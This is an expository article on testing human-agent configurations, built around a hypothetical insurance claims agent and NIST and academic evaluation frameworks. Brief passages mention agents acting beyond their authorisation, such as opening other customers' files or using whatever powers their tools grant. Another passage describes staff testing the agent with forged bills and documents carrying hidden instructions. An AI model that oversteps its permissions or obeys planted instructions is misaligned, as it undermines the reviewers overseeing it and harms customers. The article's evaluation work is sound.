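# Testing and evaluating human-agent configurations

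## Models, agents and human-agent configurations

A human-agent configuration is a set of people and AI agents working on the same task, and the arrangement between them: who does which part, who has the authority to act, what the people see on their screens, and when someone has to review an agent's output. An AI agent is a trained model (today usually a large language model) plus the software that lets the model call tools, keep a memory and work through many steps.

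Most tests of AI score a model by itself, on a fixed set of questions. An organisation that puts an agent to work depends on the model, the records the agent can reach, the people who read its output, and how much time they have to read it. Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the work of producing and judging evidence about such systems. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the purpose of TEVV as providing evidence that a system can serve the goals of a person or an organisation while keeping harm low.

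At a hypothetical insurer, an AI agent reads a claim for water damage, looks up the customer's policy, compares the repair bill with usual prices and proposes paying the claim in full, paying part of it or refusing it. A human reviewer then approves or changes the proposal.

### The four terms

The fullest definitions come from NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline that NIST wants to develop into a proposal for an international standard. Its broadest term is evaluation, which means using a documented method to find out whether and how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification is evaluation against the specification that the builders worked to, and validation is evaluation against the needs of a particular use. Testing is one of several evaluation methods and uses a strictly specified, repeatable procedure to measure defined characteristics.

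The insurer tests its agent by running a thousand closed claims through it and counting the proposals that match the decisions of a panel of senior adjusters. It evaluates the agent by comparing that count, the reviewers' comments and the cost of the errors with criteria it wrote beforehand. It verifies the agent by checking that the vendor's product meets the requirements in the order, for instance that every proposal cites a policy clause and that no payment is made without approval. It validates the agent by checking that customers of this claims office get correct decisions within a reasonable time.

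A system can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, the agent may cite a clause every time, as the order required, while the reviewers never open it. NIST notes that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the user and the context, which a vendor may not have.

The definitions are provisional. In July 2026 NIST still listed the TEVV standard as a draft outline, and in August it asked for comments by 6 October on the meaning of all four terms.

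*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) draws the lines differently. It treats testing as producing data under stated conditions and evaluation as judging that data. It then adds a "determination to field", in which an authority, typically outside the test organisation, weighs that judgment against operational need, cost and schedule, and decides whether to put the system into service. At the insurer, that authority would be the head of claims, who may well accept a mediocre result if the backlog is bad enough. It helps to keep this decision separate from the evidence, because a sound test report can still lack the information the head of claims needs.

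### Three levels of system

Richard and colleagues locate the difficulties of testing agents at three nested levels: the model, the agent and the deployed system.

The model interprets the input, reasons and selects an action. Its developers cannot yet predict its behaviour from its internal workings, so testers mostly give it chosen inputs and examine the outputs. A fault that none of those inputs triggers can surface after release. For the insurer, a model test might consist of written claims with the relevant policy text pasted in. A good score shows that the model can apply a clause to a set of facts when given both.

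The agent has to find the clause and the facts by choosing which records to query. Each output becomes the input to the next step, so an early error can alter everything after it, and two runs on the same claim can take different routes. Testers therefore need to examine the trajectory, meaning the full sequence of steps, tool calls and state changes in one run. The final proposal can be correct even when the trajectory is bad. For example, the agent may have opened another customer's file, or written to the claimant before anyone approved the decision. An agent that keeps notes from one claim to the next can also change without an update. A few weeks later, it may no longer be the same test article, which is the testers' term for the exact thing they examined. A test of the model alone cannot show any of these problems, because the model alone cannot open files or keep notes.

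Human-agent configurations belong at the level of the deployed system, which consists of the agents, the people who operate them and the organisation around them. Richard and colleagues point out that introducing an agent changes who decides what, who exchanges information with whom and who knows what. These changes affect how well people and machines perform together, even if the technology stays the same. In one of their military scenarios, an agent takes over coordination that staff officers used to do among themselves, and the checking they did in those exchanges disappears. The insurer could lose a similar check. Adjusters who draft refusals by hand sometimes ask a colleague about an odd case, and nobody would think to include that conversation in a specification.

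Operators can also start approving an agent's recommendations without checking them. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that continuously proposes new assignments for military units. The faster it produces proposals, the more work officers have, and they have the least time to intervene when operations are busiest. A high approval rate is then hard to interpret, because the rate rises both when the agent improves and when officers stop checking. Richard and colleagues advise measuring how often operators reject recommendations and recording the reasons.

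These scenarios rest on reasoning rather than experiments. Richard and colleagues extracted 240 test practices from 26 documents, mainly from US, UK and NATO sources, interviewed about a dozen experts, and asked which assumptions behind these practices would be weakened by agents. They name human supervision as one such assumption but largely leave it unassessed, because evidence on it requires studies with human subjects, which their material did not include. NIST notes more generally that what works well in one evaluation may perform differently when people or organisations interact with it in another way.

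### Why the model's score does not settle the choice

Suppose the insurer has chosen its agent and can use it in three ways. A reviewer can check every proposal without time pressure and with access to the whole file. A reviewer can work through a fast queue, with perhaps a minute for each claim. Or the insurer can let the proposals take effect without review. The model and its score are the same in all three arrangements, so the insurer cannot use the score to rank them.

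An agent's score does not show which kinds of claims the agent gets wrong. If the agent misses inflated repair bills and the reviewer is good at spotting them, review removes many of the agent's mistakes, but if the reviewer misses them too, review adds little on the claims where the insurer needs it. Two agents with equal scores can differ completely in how far their errors overlap with the reviewer's, and the insurer cannot find out which one it has without looking at the reviewer's errors as well.

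Results also depend on how the reviewer handles the agent's advice, since people accept bad proposals and reject good ones. A reviewer who corrects ten mistakes but introduces twelve makes the results worse than the agent's alone, however capable the reviewer and agent are separately. The same reviewer may also behave quite differently in a fast queue than with plenty of time.

Review also takes time, which costs money and keeps customers waiting. If the agent is nearly always right on small, routine claims, carefully checking each one may cost more than the errors it prevents. For a disputed claim on a flooded house, a careful check is probably worth the cost. The best arrangement may therefore differ by type of claim, which a single average score doesn't show.

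### The most accurate AI and the best teammate

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) formulated part of this problem mathematically. They noted that the best-ranked tennis player is not necessarily the best doubles partner, and asked whether the most accurate model might likewise not be the best one to advise a person.

In their setting the person sees the model's recommendation and its stated confidence, and then either accepts the recommendation or ignores it and solves the task unaided. A correct decision earns 1. A mistake costs β. Solving the task costs a further λ in time and effort, whatever the outcome. If a recommendation has probability p of being right, accepting it is worth p − (1 − p)β on average. If the person is right with probability a, solving the task is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ. A rational person accepts when the value of accepting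 is at least as high, which works out as

p ≥ a − λ / (1 + β).

For a person who never errs, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75. When the model's confidence is below that, the person redoes the work, so whether the model was right makes no difference to the team. Ordinary training still rewards accuracy on those cases. A model that is too simple to get everything right can therefore help the team more by giving up accuracy on low-confidence cases in exchange for more correct answers on the cases the person will accept.

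To test this, Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers, either linear models or small neural networks, on two synthetic datasets and four real ones, which covered credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. They trained each classifier once in the usual way and once to maximise the team's expected utility, which is its average payoff under the rules above. On a synthetic dataset they had built to show the effect, training for utility lowered the linear model's accuracy by 16.5 percentage points, from 85.8%, but raised expected utility from 0.524 to more than 0.6. On the hospital data, it lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points and raised expected utility from 0.694 to 0.760.

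The gain depended on how accurate the person was. On one credit dataset, retraining the linear model added 0.133 to expected utility when the modelled person was right 80% of the time, and 0.013 when the person was always right.

This result supports a weaker conclusion than the title suggests. Expected utility depends on the confidence that the model assigns to the right answer. When Bansal and colleagues instead scored the actual right and wrong decisions, the retrained classifiers did worse than the ordinary ones on all four real datasets, with both types of model. An exhaustive search on simplified two-feature versions of the data found classifiers that beat the ordinary ones on actual decisions, but on only two of the four real datasets and by less than 0.01. The choice of measure can even change whether using AI appears better than having the person work alone. On the same credit data,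 the ordinary linear model was 73% accurate and gave the team an expected utility of 0.487, below the 0.5 that the flawless person would earn alone. Scored on actual decisions, the same pairing reached 0.575.

The study used a modelled user and no real participants. It assumed that this user is rational, is equally accurate on every case, and treats the model's stated confidence as correct. Bansal and colleagues warn that accepting whatever a confident system recommends could be dangerous in real use, and they call for studies with human subjects.

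The mechanism still applies to the insurer, even without retraining. Suppose agent A is slightly more accurate overall than agent B, but only because it does better on doubtful claims that the reviewer reworks anyway, while B makes fewer mistakes on the claims that the reviewer approves at a glance. B is then the better choice with the reviewer in place, although A would be better without one. The ranking of the agents depends on the configuration, but a table of model scores would put A first in both cases.

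### What single-model tests are still good for

Standalone tests are still useful. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should move towards testing human-AI teams, but they would still keep standalone tests because these answer a different question. They propose three tiers. Standalone benchmarks screen for basic capability quickly and cheaply. Stand-ins for the human, such as programs that simulate a user, help designers try out forms of collaboration at moderate cost. Trials with real participants are slow and expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues reserve them mainly for systems close to deployment. Their larger aim is to steer AI away from replacing workers, but one can accept the tiers without sharing that aim.

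Standalone tests are most clearly useful to the insurer for screening. If a model cannot apply a policy clause when given both the clause and the facts, the insurer can drop it without taking up a reviewer's time. Standalone tests also allow the insurer to compare many candidates under identical conditions, which is difficult when people are involved, because they get tired and learn as they go. A large gap in scores is informative, but a small one should not decide the purchase, as agents A and B illustrate.

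Regression checks are the other routine use. When the vendor updates the model, the insurer can rerun the same claims to see whether anything that used to work has broken. A lower score is a good reason to hold the update back, but a higher score is a weaker reason to accept it, because the new version may make its remaining errors on a type of claim where reviewers have learned to trust the old one.

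Even automated benchmark testing is immature. NIST acknowledged in its draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation were only starting to appear.

### What a configuration test has to answer

In *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the US Department of the Air Force, a National Academies committee proposes judging a human-AI system in operation by how well its users perform their tasks. Its basic measure of success compares the system with the human alone, the AI alone and the previous version of the system. The committee also found that the Department had no standard, repeatable process for making such measurements.

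For the insurer, the comparison leads to a list of questions:

- Which agent, which reviewers, which screen and which review rules did the test cover, and what change to any of them would make the result out of date?
- Does the configuration decide claims better than the reviewers alone, the agent alone and the insurer's present way of working?
- When the agent is wrong, how often does the reviewer catch the error, and when the agent is right, how often does the reviewer overrule it?
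- How much time does review take, and at what queue speed does it stop catching errors?
- Did the agent do anything on the way to its proposal that the reviewer could not see and would not have allowed?
- Were the people and the claims in the test enough like those in the claims office for the result to hold there?

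## Describing a configuration so that it can be tested

Before the insurer can answer any of these questions, it has to write down what it is testing. The description "AI with a human in the loop" is too vague, because it covers arrangements that fail in opposite ways.

Singh and Szajnfarber (2023), systems engineers at George Washington University, found the phrase in use for self-driving cars, missile defence and email filters. One of their examples is Patriot, a US missile-defence system with two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator overrides it, so it would still fire if the operator looked away for a minute.

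Some authors say "in the loop" when the system needs the person's action and "on the loop" when the person only supervises. But usage is inconsistent, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the vocabulary "vexingly ambiguous". The word "loop" is also unclear. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI, points out that it can mean anything from strategic decisions to a single task in real time, and that a person's involvement can change during an operation. At the insurer, the reviewer who approves a claim and the head of claims who sets the payment limits once a quarter are both in a loop.

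Policies tend to be just as broad. Singh and Szajnfarber, in *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, quote a US defence directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many different arrangements would satisfy that wording, so a tester cannot derive a test from it. Vague wording can also lead people to blame the wrong party. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop set-ups often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and warns against making the human a scapegoat.

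### Who performs each function

In engineering, function allocation means assigning each part of a task to a person, a machine or both. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can choose a different level of automation for each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic.

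The insurer's agent acquires information by fetching the policy and the repair bill, and analyses it by comparing the bill with usual prices. The agent and the reviewer share the choice of action, since the agent proposes an action and the reviewer decides. The payment system carries out the decision. Another insurer might use the same model only to fetch documents and leave everything else to the adjuster.

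The stages help a tester locate errors. An agent may wrongly propose a refusal because it never fetched the plumber's report, or because it fetched the report and misread the policy. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary might catch a misreading but is unlikely to notice a missing document.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each allocation mainly by its effects on people, including workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill loss. Reliability and the consequences of errors were secondary criteria. But an allocation does not specify who can start or stop the work. Two insurers could divide the four stages identically, yet one could hold every payment until the reviewer approves it while the other pays automatically at the end of the day.

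### Who has to act, and who can step in

In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) turned these choices into a decision tree. They use "architecture" to mean the allocation of tasks together with the relationship between human and AI. The first question in the tree is whose action is strictly necessary to complete the task: the human's, the AI's or both.

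If both the human and the AI are necessary, the next questions in the tree are whether the human does part of the task or directs the AI, and whether the AI presents one plan or several. If only one side is necessary, the next question is who decides when the other side gets involved. In oversight, the overseer chooses when to intervene, while in delegation the side doing the work has to ask for help. One remaining question is whether the helper or overseer can control the system directly or only influence it, for instance through a warning. The other is whether a human overseer can act before the AI's action is final, while the AI is operating, or afterwards.

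The table applies the resulting architectures to the insurer.

| Whose action is necessary | Architecture | What it could look like at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Human-AI team | The agent decides storm claims and an adjuster decides burst-pipe claims |
| Both | Human approver | The agent makes one proposal, and nothing happens until the reviewer approves it |
| Both | Human selector | The agent presents several possible settlements and the reviewer picks one |
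| AI | Command by veto | The payment goes out at the end of the day unless the reviewer blocks it |
| AI | Human supervisor | The reviewer watches the agent work and can take over a claim |
| AI | Executive command | The head of claims switches the agent to more cautious settings |
| AI | Human feedback loop | Reviewers check closed claims and send corrections |
| AI | Human along the loop | The agent hands claims it is unsure about to an adjuster |
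| AI | Human under the loop | The agent asks an adjuster for information and then decides |
| Human | AI on the loop | The adjuster decides, but the agent can override the decision |
| Human | AI over the loop | The agent warns the adjuster that a bill looks inflated |
| Human | AI along the loop | The adjuster hands a claim to the agent |
| Human | AI under the loop | The adjuster asks the agent for a price comparison |

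The same function can appear in several of these forms. A lane-departure system may warn the driver or steer the car back into its lane. One configuration can also combine several architectures. The insurer might require approval for large claims and use command by veto for small ones.

The architecture determines what a test should look for. When a reviewer must approve each proposal, the tester needs to know how many bad ones the reviewer approves. With command by veto, the reviewer also has to notice the error before the payment goes out. When the agent hands over only the claims it is unsure about, nobody sees the ones it is confident about but gets wrong, so the test has to include plenty of those.

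### What each side sees

The tree leaves out much of what each side knows when it acts. For example, in an architecture with a human approver, the approver may see the agent's proposal immediately or only after forming a judgment.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of combining human and AI judgments. In the usual method, the AI recommends a decision and a person accepts or rejects it. In the other, the person and the AI judge independently, and a check then shows whether they agree. The paper reports higher accuracy with independent judgments. A description that says only "the reviewer and the agent both assess the claim" would fit either method.

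The insurer therefore has to specify what appears on the reviewer's screen and in what order. It should also specify what the agent sees, because if the agent can read earlier reviewers' comments on a claim, its proposal is no longer an independent opinion.

### The minefield simulation

Singh and Szajnfarber built a simulation to find out how much the architecture matters when the technology stays the same. They published the most detailed account of it in *INSIGHT* (2026), the magazine of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE).

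An uncrewed ground vehicle has to cross a minefield on a grid of points joined by roads. A drone scans the road ahead, and a human or an AI classifies it as clear or mined. If the road appears to be mined, the system scans the adjacent roads and chooses another one. A straight road takes 20 minutes and a diagonal one about 28. The vehicle survives hitting a mine, but removing the mine takes 60 minutes.

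The study combined seven ways of classifying roads with three ways of choosing an alternative, which gives 21 architectures. Besides human only and AI only, the classification methods were:

- **Human-AI team:** the human classifies grassy and rocky roads, and the AI classifies swampy, sandy and wooded ones.
- **Human approver:** the AI classifies the road, and the human accepts the answer if the AI's confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise redoes the work.
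- **Human along the loop:** the AI passes the road to the human when its own confidence is low.
- **AI along the loop:** the human passes the road to the AI when the human's confidence is low.
- **AI on the loop:** both classify the road, and when they disagree, the AI's answer wins only if its confidence is at least 5% higher.

To choose an alternative road, the AI picked the one with the lowest expected time. With traversal time T, removal time R and confidence c that the road is clear, that time is

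T + (1 − c)R.

If the AI is 80% confident that a straight road is clear, the road's expected time is 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 32 minutes. A diagonal road with 95% confidence has an expected time of about 31 minutes, so the AI would choose the diagonal road even though it is longer. In a second version, the system ranked the roads by safety and by progress towards the goal, and a human selector chose the one with the best combined rank. In the third, executive command, the system used the AI's rule but became more cautious after hitting a mine and bolder when the journey took twice as long as expected.

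The AI was more accurate on sandy ground (80–85%, against the human's 70–80%), and the human was more accurate on grass (75–85%, against the AI's 65–75%). The human also tired with each decision, which lowered the bottom of their accuracy range by 0.3% and the top by 0.2%, up to a limit, and made them more willing to rely on the AI.

Singh and Szajnfarber varied the map size from 5 × 5 to 15 × 15 points, with mines on a quarter of the roads. Separately, they compared mixed terrain with single-terrain maps. They ran each environment 5,000 times and recorded the average journey time and the number of mines hit.

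On small maps, the number of mines hit was similar across the architectures. On larger maps, the risk rose markedly in the human-only and human-approver architectures as the human tired, while it held steady with AI-only classification and the human-AI team was fairly robust. The human-approver architecture is the closest to the insurer's.

To analyse the effect of terrain, the researchers measured how much each architecture's results changed between the mixed map and a single-terrain map, then compared these changes for all 210 pairs of architectures. They counted a pair as different only if the difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and had at least a small effect size. On sandy ground, the change in journey time differed between the two architectures in 161 pairs (77%), and the change in the number of mines hit differed in 146 (70%). On wooded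 ground, the figures were 52 (25%) and 38 (18%).

The "human only" and "AI along the loop" configurations were the least sensitive to terrain, though they were not always the fastest or safest. "Human approver" and "human along the loop" were the most sensitive. The "human-AI team" also varied a lot, because on a single-terrain map one side does all the classifying instead of sharing it.

### Why mixed systems can fall outside the range

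In their 2025 slides, Singh and Szajnfarber report an analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain. They found significant effects of the architecture, the environment and their interaction. The interaction means that the effect of an architecture depended on where the vehicle was operating. The slides do not include effect sizes. With thousands of simulated runs, even a tiny difference can be significant, so the effect sizes in the later paper are more informative.

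The slides also report that mixed systems did not fall between the human-only and AI-only cases. Testing only those two cases may therefore not show how a combination will perform, and the accuracy ranges in the INCOSE paper show why. If all five terrains are equally common and accuracy is at the midpoint of each range, the AI alone classifies 69.5% of roads correctly and a rested human 74%. The human-AI team also reaches 74%, although its human classifies only two roads in five.

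If we include fatigue and read the percentages as percentage points, the accuracy of the human working alone drops to about 69% after 20 roads, just below the AI's. The human in the team has classified only about eight roads by then, and the team's accuracy is still about 73%, higher than that of the human or the AI alone.

Mixed systems can also perform somewhere between humans alone and AI alone. Singh and Szajnfarber's slides on an earlier, smaller version of the simulation report average times of 75.6 minutes for the AI alone, 101.8 for a human-AI combination and 212 for humans alone. The AI hit an average of 0.26 mines per run, and the other two hit none. Another slide gives 137 minutes for humans alone, so the order of the three times is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. The insurer cannot assume either pattern, so it has to test the combination directly.

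### What the simulated human leaves out

The main limit of these results is that no people took part. The simulated human follows rules, and Singh and Szajnfarber chose the rate of fatigue to illustrate a possible effect. In the calculation above, the human falls to the AI's level after 18 roads, but at half the rate of fatigue this would take 36 roads. The simulation can show that fatigue affects some architectures more than others, but not how quickly real operators tire.

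The simulated human is also better than a real one in some respects. The INCOSE paper assumes that both the human and the AI know exactly how accurate they are, that the human never slows down, and that a human is always available. The last assumption failed at Waymo, a driverless taxi company with fewer remote helpers than vehicles, when a power outage in San Francisco stalled many of its vehicles at once. A storm could similarly send thousands of doubtful claims to the insurer's few reviewers on the same day.

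Simulations like this one are most useful for deciding which architectures are worth testing with people, the use Singh proposes in his thesis, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*. The insurer would need a diagram of the workflow, estimates of how accurate the agent and reviewers are on each type of claim, the expected range of claims, and a rule for how the agent and reviewers interact. It could then drop any architecture that does badly under every plausible estimate, before taking up reviewers' time.

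### The configuration record

The insurer has to describe more than the architecture. Two offices can both use a human approver but give that person different training, screens and amounts of time. A written configuration record specifies these details. The entries below are invented.

| Item | The insurer's entry | Example of a change that creates a new test article |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and settings | The vendor updates the model |
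| Instructions | Full text of the agent's instructions, with date | Someone rewrites the rule on partial payments |
| Tools | Policy database, price list, letter drafting | The agent gains access to web search |
| Permissions | Can read the current claimant's file and draft a payment, but cannot send it | The agent can send small payments |
| Memory | Deletes all notes after each claim | The agent keeps notes between claims |
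| Reviewers | Adjusters with two years' experience and a one-day course on the agent's errors | New staff review claims without the course |
| Workload | At most 25 claims an hour, in shifts of up to four hours | The limit rises to 40 claims an hour |
| Interface | Shows the file first, then the proposal and the clause it cites | The proposal appears first |
| Authority and escalation | The reviewer must approve every proposal, and disputed refusals go to a senior adjuster | Proposals take effect after 24 hours without a reply |

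The model version alone does not identify the test article. Richard and colleagues note that an agent's behaviour can change through its instructions, tools, operating rules and memory while the model version stays the same. People's behaviour can also change while the agent stays the same. If the insurer moves the agent's proposal to the top of the screen, for example, the reviewers read each file with that answer already in mind.

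The permissions entry should describe what the software allows the agent to do. In one of their military scenarios, Richard and colleagues describe an agent that uses whatever authority its tools give it, whether or not a commander has explicitly authorised the action. If the insurer's agent has an account that can send payments, an instruction not to send them doesn't remove that ability, so the record should list everything the account can do.

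Memory is harder to describe because an agent that keeps notes changes with every claim. Freezing the memory would keep the agent as it was tested, but could defeat the purpose of having memory. The insurer avoids this problem by deleting the notes after each claim. If it later finds that the agent needs the notes, it should save a copy of the memory when it tests the agent and set a date for retesting.

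Some human changes are also gradual, such as reviewers gaining experience or the number of claims rising. Treating every small change as a new test article would be pointless, so the record should give limits where it can, such as 25 claims an hour. The insurer can then replace one trained adjuster with another without repeating the tests, provided that the new adjuster meets the description and the tests included a reasonable range of adjusters who meet it.

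Old test results may not apply to a new kind of claim, even if the test article hasn't changed. In the simulation, the same architectures performed differently when only the terrain changed, and the INCOSE paper concludes that shifts in context should trigger a retest. The record should therefore also state which claims the test covered. If the insurer tested the configuration on burst pipes, it needs new evidence to use it for river floods, even if every entry in the table is the same.

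A new test article may require repeating only some of the tests. If only the screen has changed, the insurer can keep its results from testing the agent alone and repeat just the trial with reviewers. If the vendor has replaced the model, the insurer has to repeat both.

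## How published frameworks organise the testing

The configuration record specifies what the insurer is testing, but not which tests to run. NIST has published several documents on that question since 2023, all of them voluntary. They differ in what is tested, what role people have, what is measured and how much is left to the organisation. In most of them, people use the system, attack it or judge its output. The insurer's reviewer is part of what is being tested, which these documents rarely cover.

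### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for use in any industry. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025), a survey of such guidance, describes mapping as gathering information from everyone involved to identify risks, and measuring as choosing methods to analyse and monitor them.

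Several provisions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework concern people and AI together. Under "govern", an organisation should define the different roles and responsibilities in its human-AI configurations and in the oversight of its AI systems. Under "map", it should define, assess and document both its processes for human oversight and the proficiency of its operators. Under "measure", it should test performance in conditions similar to those of deployment, and any human subjects should represent the relevant population. NIST's 2024 companion profile on generative AI also uses "human-AI configuration" as the name of a risk, which covers people relying too much on a system, rejecting it without good reason or becoming emotionally attached to it.

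The insurer's configuration record already covers the roles, and a trial with its own adjusters on real claims would meet the conditions under "measure". But the framework sets no test or threshold. The insurer has to assess its oversight process and decide whether to do so by counting the errors reviewers miss or by asking the head of claims whether she is satisfied with the reviewers.

### The outline of a TEVV standard

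The framework calls for a TEVV methodology but doesn't supply one. NIST's July 2025 outline, the source of the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation used earlier, was a first step towards one. NIST proposes that organisations state the objectives, derive requirements from them, and then build a process that can show whether the system meets the requirements. One planned appendix would work through examples and another would summarise current methods. NIST leaves detailed recommendations out of the main text because it thinks the methods are changing too fast to standardise.

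The most useful part of NIST's outline for human-agent configurations is its explanation of why AI is hard to test. Engineers usually test a complicated system by testing its parts and then the connections between them. NIST gives reasons why this often fails for AI at three levels.

The individual parts are already hard to analyse, because a model's complexity makes it hard to trace an output to its causes and the training data may be unavailable or too large to review. The parts then go into a larger technical system, where an unpredictable model can disrupt whatever developers build on top of it. Knowledge is also scattered among companies at this level, so the customer knows how the system will be used but lacks the developer's technical insight. Finally, people and organisations interact with the whole, and they and the system influence each other's behaviour.

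The insurer therefore cannot test the agent and the reviewers separately and add up the results, because a reviewer who reads files carefully when working alone may skim them when they come with a fluent proposal from the agent.

Testing every combination is no solution either. NIST warns of a combinatorial explosion of system elements and situations. If the insurer wants to cover four types of claim, three levels of reviewer experience, two screen layouts and three versions of the agent's instructions, it has 72 combinations to test. At 100 claims each, reviewers would have to decide 7,200 claims, which takes 288 hours at 25 claims an hour. The insurer will have to choose a few combinations and justify its choice.

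NIST also describes limits on what testing can show. It expects many findings to be probabilities, which depend on a sample from which the organisation can generalise. It treats findings as specific to the time of the test, because the environment changes and some systems keep learning. Some objectives cannot be measured at all, because nobody can turn them into criteria precise enough to test.

For these cases, NIST points to methods from psychology, anthropology and other fields that study human behaviour. Interviews with users can be very useful, but they are less precise and can be biased by the interviewer's own views. An organisation may also assess a broad concept such as user satisfaction directly instead of breaking it into small metrics for automated testing. The insurer might do this for the clarity of its refusal letters, which a panel of customers can probably judge better than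 a readability formula can.

The outline therefore explains why a configuration needs its own test, but leaves the design of that test to the organisation.

### Objections to the outline and its progress

NIST asked for comments by 12 September 2025. On that day TechNet (2025), an association of technology companies, welcomed the decision to write an overarching framework. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked NIST to put adversarial testing at the core of the evaluation process and to add "purple teaming", in which the people who attack a system work with those who defend it. It also asked for continuous monitoring and a fuller treatment of agents.

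The request about agents is justified, but its wording is too narrow for the insurer. The Chamber describes agentic or autonomous systems as ones that can operate independently of human oversight, whereas a reviewer must approve every proposal from the insurer's agent. The agent's main risk is that the reviewer approves without checking, and guidance written only for unsupervised agents could easily leave that risk out.

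The requests for adversarial testing are also ambiguous. As NIST itself had noted, people in AI use "red teaming" in ways that conflict with each other and with how other fields use the term. An insurer that orders a red-team test from a vendor should therefore say whether it wants experts to try to break into the agent's account or ordinary staff to try to persuade the agent to make a bad payment.

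NIST is developing preliminary standards, which it calls zero drafts, on two of the four topics it originally offered. One covers documenting models and datasets, and the other covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). By the end of July 2026, NIST had published a full draft of the documentation standard, but the TEVV standard was still at the outline stage. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, a task group in NIST's AI consortium is now working on the TEVV draft.

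Once the draft is finished, NIST will submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the relevant international body. If the committee proposes it and the international body accepts it, the text will go through the ordinary process for ISO and IEC standards, where NIST will have no more say than any other contributor. A published standard is probably some way off, and its wording may differ considerably from the outline.

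Even then the standard would be voluntary, though voluntary documents can gain force in other ways. The Cloud Security Alliance calls the zero drafts "pre-regulatory compliance anchors", meaning that companies may align with them before any regulator requires it. It also reports that in February 2026 the US Treasury released a risk management framework for financial services, which has 230 control objectives and is aligned with NIST's framework. The insurer can make any of these documents binding on its vendor by writing it into the contract.

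### TEVV-Athlon

NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft, published in August 2026, sets out a method for organisations to build their own assessments of anything from a statistical model to an agentic system.

*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) describes a method with four stages: "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". The organisation begins with what it wants to find out, decides what to measure and how, runs the tests, and interprets the results for the decision it has to make. NIST calls the resulting assessment a TEVV-Athlon. AI systems go through a set of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks that relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

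Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, likes the draft because it contains no standard list of tests. In his experience, organisations become good at showing that they completed an assessment, which doesn't mean they assessed the right risk. He reports that NIST cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A developer can tune a system to a benchmark without improving it in actual use. NIST therefore recommends several complementary methods and some real-world testing.

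The law also applies to human review. If the insurer pays its vendor a bonus for a high approval rate, the vendor can earn it by making the agent's explanations more persuasive instead of making its proposals more accurate.

### A TEVV-Athlon for the insurer

At the first stage, the head of claims states the decision and what it depends on. She is deciding whether to use the agent for water damage claims, with a reviewer approving each proposal. She will do so if customers get correct decisions at least as often as they do now, wrongful refusals do not increase, and the average claim takes less of an adjuster's time.

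At the second stage, her staff choose the tests. The table shows one possible set. An Event is an occasion for testing, Tools are the materials and instruments used in it, and Blocks are the pieces of evidence it produces.

| Event | Tools | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent handles 1,000 closed claims by itself | Decisions by a panel of senior adjusters, and a log of every file the agent opens | Correct proposals, wrongful refusals, unnecessary access to files |
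| Staff try to deceive the agent | Forged repair bills, and documents with hidden instructions | Forgeries that the agent proposes to pay |
| Reviewers decide 300 claims with the agent | The normal screen and queue, a clock, the panel's decisions | Errors caught, correct proposals overruled, minutes per claim |
| Reviewers decide 300 similar claims without the agent | The present screen, a clock, the panel's decisions | Correct decisions, wrongful refusals, minutes per claim |
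| Reviewers use the agent on small live claims for four weeks | Complaints, reopened claims, interviews with reviewers | Errors that customers notice, changes in how reviewers work |

Testing in this order can save reviewers' time. If the agent opens files it has no reason to open, the insurer can return it to the vendor before involving any reviewers.

In the third stage, the staff run the Events. They should keep the configuration record unchanged throughout, because otherwise they will combine evidence about different test articles.

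In the fourth stage, evaluators begin to compare results across the Events. Suppose the agent alone gets 94% of the closed claims right, reviewers working with it get 92%, and reviewers without it get 89%. Reviewers working with the agent do better than reviewers do at present, which is the improvement the head of claims wanted, but the figures also suggest that review makes the agent's decisions slightly worse. Before she concludes that, her staff should check whether the reviewers happened to get harder claims, and whether a two-point gap could be due to chance with only 300 claims. They should also look at which errors the review removed. If reviewers caught most of the wrongful refusals and introduced several small overpayments, she may well prefer to have them review the agent's decisions despite the lower score.

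Marks suggests questions that would have helped her at this point: what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose these measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what it did not test. The insurer in this example did not test storm conditions, when thousands of claims arrive at once, so it has no results on how reviewers behave in a long queue.

The TEVV-Athlon method lets the organisation choose both the objectives and the Events, which has a drawback that Marks does not discuss. An insurer that writes down only "the agent should be accurate" could probably complete all four stages without testing any reviewers. The method can accommodate a good test of a configuration, but the organisation has to know that it needs one.

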